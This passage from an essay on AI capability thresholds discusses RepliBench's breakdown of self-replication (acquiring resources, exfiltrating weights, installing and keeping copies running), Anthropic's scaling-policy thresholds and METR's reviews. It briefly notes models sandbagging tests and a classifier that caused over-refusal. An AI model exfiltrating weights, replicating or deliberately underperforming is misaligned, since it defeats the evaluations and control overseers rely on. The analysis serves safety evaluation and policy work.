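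The proposal relies on developers reporting facts that may hurt them. Pistillo and Stix expected developers to be frank with the institutes because most institutes neither regulate nor compete with them. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic makes such frankness less likely in the United States, where the government's AI testing centre belongs to the department that sent the letter. A developer that reports a worrying capability to the centre might now expect an export control as a result. The paper suggests legal protection for those who report in good faith, modelled on European money-laundering law, and this seems more necessary now than it did in 2024.

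### RepliBench

Britain's AI Security Institute built a test on these lines, RepliBench, and published it in April 2025. It covers autonomous replication, a model's ability to spread and maintain copies of itself without help. Testing the whole ability at once would mean letting a model loose on real computers, so the institute divided it into four domains:

- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power;
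- taking model weights out of the place where they are stored;
- installing a copy on new computers;
- keeping that copy running for a long time.

The four domains contain 20 families of tasks and 86 individual tasks. Of the five models the institute tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when the institute counted only the hardest version of each. The score is generous because it is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 7 per cent of its attempts would score about 52 per cent if the attempts are independent.

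The models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and remove weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat, but that the full ability could soon emerge if they improved in these areas or a person helped them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60 per cent for the best models, up from 5 per cent in 2023. That figure predates all the models of 2026, which are much better at long tasks.

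Research ability is harder to divide into tasks with clear right answers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. It ran a few tests, including an open-ended research project, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and an exercise in conceptual argument. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported that the skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

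### Four skills in a chain

Suppose a dangerous task requires a model to succeed at all four of the skills involved, and success at each is independent of the others. If the model succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁴.

| Success rate on each skill | Success on the whole task | Gain on the whole task from one more percentage point on every skill |
|---|---|---|
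| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.1 points |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.5 points |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 2.0 points |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.9 points |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 3.4 points |

Testing skills separately gives early warning because it detects progress that a test of the whole task would miss. If a task requires four independent skills and a model succeeds at each 30 per cent of the time, a tester who ran the whole task 20 times would have an 85 per cent chance of seeing no successes. Testing each skill 20 times would produce about six successes each. If a later model succeeded at each skill 50 per cent of the time, the tester would see a large improvement on the separate skills, but the model would still fail the whole task 94 per cent of the time.

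When the success rate on each skill rises from 0.5 to 0.9, success on the whole task becomes more than ten times as likely. A developer that tested only the whole task might see it go from nearly impossible to likely within one or two releases.

Treating the four steps as independent is a simplification. A model that handles one skill well usually handles the others well too, and the same easy or hard circumstances may affect all four. If the four steps always succeeded or failed together, the success rate for the whole task at p = 0.8 would be 0.8 rather than 0.41. Retrying each failed step once would raise the success rate per step from 0.8 to 0.96, and the rate for the whole task to 0.85. Errors that build up over a long task would lower it.

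Models are also rarely equally good at every skill a task requires. If a task requires four skills and a model succeeds at three of them 95 per cent of the time and at the fourth only 20 per cent, it completes the task 17 per cent of the time. A human accomplice who takes over the fourth skill raises that to 86 per cent. On RepliBench the weak skill was passing identity checks, which most adults can do easily, so a low score on one precursor is much less reassuring if a criminal could supply the missing skill.

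### Thresholds on harms and thresholds on skills

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds of both kinds.

| Threshold | What it measures | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | End harm: significant help to people with basic technical training | Filters on the model's answers, vetted access for trusted users, protection against theft of the weights |
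| Novel chemical or biological weapons | End harm: replacing scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same protections over a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers on detecting threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enabling skills plus access: some autonomy and subterfuge in systems that people rely on heavily | Published reports on abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
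| Automated research | Enabling skill: replacing the company's researchers, or greatly speeding up AI progress | Much stronger security, logs of all critical development work, outside review |

The threshold for novel weapons is defined by a harm, but it focuses on one scarce component, the expertise of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The nuclear suppliers similarly listed the parts that few factories could make.

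According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), OpenAI sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The first two concern harms, while self-improvement is an enabling skill. Hacking can also be an enabling skill. OpenAI has a separate threshold for it, but in 2024 Anthropic treated exploiting software flaws as one step towards autonomy.

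Anthropic's research threshold has changed repeatedly. In March 2025 the company split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher if it could dramatically speed up progress. By February 2026 Anthropic (2026) found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the lower level, and called the judgements involved more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements.

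### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic now counts the research threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, explains much of the doubling. In the policy's example, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold in a normal year, so it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed.

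On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

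METR had published its own findings five days before the announcement. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

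METR also looked back at the models that Anthropic had in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed at that time. A valve that measures 4.9 millimetres is clearly under a 5-millimetre limit, but the speed of AI research is so uncertain that a figure of 1.97 cannot settle whether a company is above or below 2.

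Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the published evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the redacted material. She explains why doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the underlying skill. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.

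On this model, a company's researchers would be working twice as fast well before its overall progress doubled, so their speed would be a better early warning if anybody could measure it. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey for its February report was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also criticised the company for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

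Allowing forecasts partly solves the problem that benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But outsiders cannot check a forecast that Anthropic has not published. The prospectus does not name the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when.

The duties that follow are extensive, but none requires Anthropic to stop developing stronger models. The company plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of critical development work, and safeguard testing meant to find more bypasses than its paid outside testers do. AI systems will search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

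### Vague, useful and simultaneous

Experts interviewed in 2024 repeatedly complained that definitions of dangerous AI capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability and others to withhold reports that legal protections may not cover. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) criticised Anthropic for not specifying which capabilities would put a model into its next safety level, even though the company expected to reach that level within two years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company zero per cent for quantifying the risk it would accept, because a phrase like "threaten national security" contains no quantity.

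Testing single skills answers part of this complaint, because a tester can define "install a program on a rented computer" far more exactly than "autonomy". But testers must then use a score on a narrow task to judge the general skill, and China's agent scores have the same weakness. Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests and now relies on written arguments that outsiders review. It states that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Outside review works only if the reviewers are independent and see enough evidence. METR wrote that on the evidence in the February report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, and that it agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

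A harder objection is that customers pay for the same skills that enable dangerous capabilities. Renting a server, installing software on it and keeping it running are steps towards replication, but they are also part of a system administrator's job. Programming is a large part of AI research, and Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. The export control definition of intrusion software had the same problem. Experts also disagree about whether automated research is a warning sign. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says that some observers expect automated research to lead to rapid acceleration and a loss of human control, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

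The objection that thresholds take a skill away from customers applies mainly to measures that limit use, such as the classifier that made Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often. If a threshold only requires the developer to report a score or guard the weights better, customers keep the product and the developer bears the cost.

The most damaging objection to early warning is that models gain these skills together. General improvements in training raise planning, programming and tool use at once, so the precursors may not arrive in the order that Pistillo and Stix's zones assume. If one new model's success rate rose from 0.5 to 0.9 on each of the four skills in the chain, an alarm set at 0.8 would go off only when the model could already complete the whole task about two times in three. Anthropic's first policy tried to guard against this with a safety buffer that allowed for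 a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

RepliBench offers some evidence that precursors can give useful warning. Models were good at renting computers while still poor at passing identity checks, and the rise from 5 to 60 per cent took about two years. That was enough time to act on a warning, though faster research would shorten it. Developers can also set lower thresholds and test more often, including during training. None of this helps if a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which Pistillo and Stix count as a late precursor of scheming.

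### Alarm or ban

A policy can use the same skill as an alarm or as the basis for a ban. When a model passes an alarm threshold, its developer must respond, for example by reporting the result, running harder tests or improving security. When a model passes a ban threshold, its developer must not release it or continue developing it until some condition is met.

Developers can set the threshold for reporting a capability lower than the threshold for banning a model, because a false alarm leads only to a report and some testing. A mistaken ban takes a useful product from everyone, so it requires better evidence that the model can do harm, usually evidence about the whole task. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that developers must report and those that trigger a pause.

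The chain shows how large such a buffer might be. Suppose the alarm goes off when a model succeeds at each skill half the time, and the ban applies when it completes the whole task half the time, which requires a success rate of about 0.84 on each skill. If each release adds 10 percentage points to every skill, the developer has until the fourth release after the alarm to prepare, or until the second if each release adds 20 points.

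A buffer is useful only if somebody can stop development at the end of it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the world should build that ability now. They expect advanced AI to lead to human extinction by default, and favour an internationally coordinated halt to the most advanced development until researchers can show that it is safe to continue. They would enforce the halt mainly through chips rather than tests of AI skills.

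Anthropic's policy allows but does not require the company to pause when a model crosses the research threshold. The company says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.
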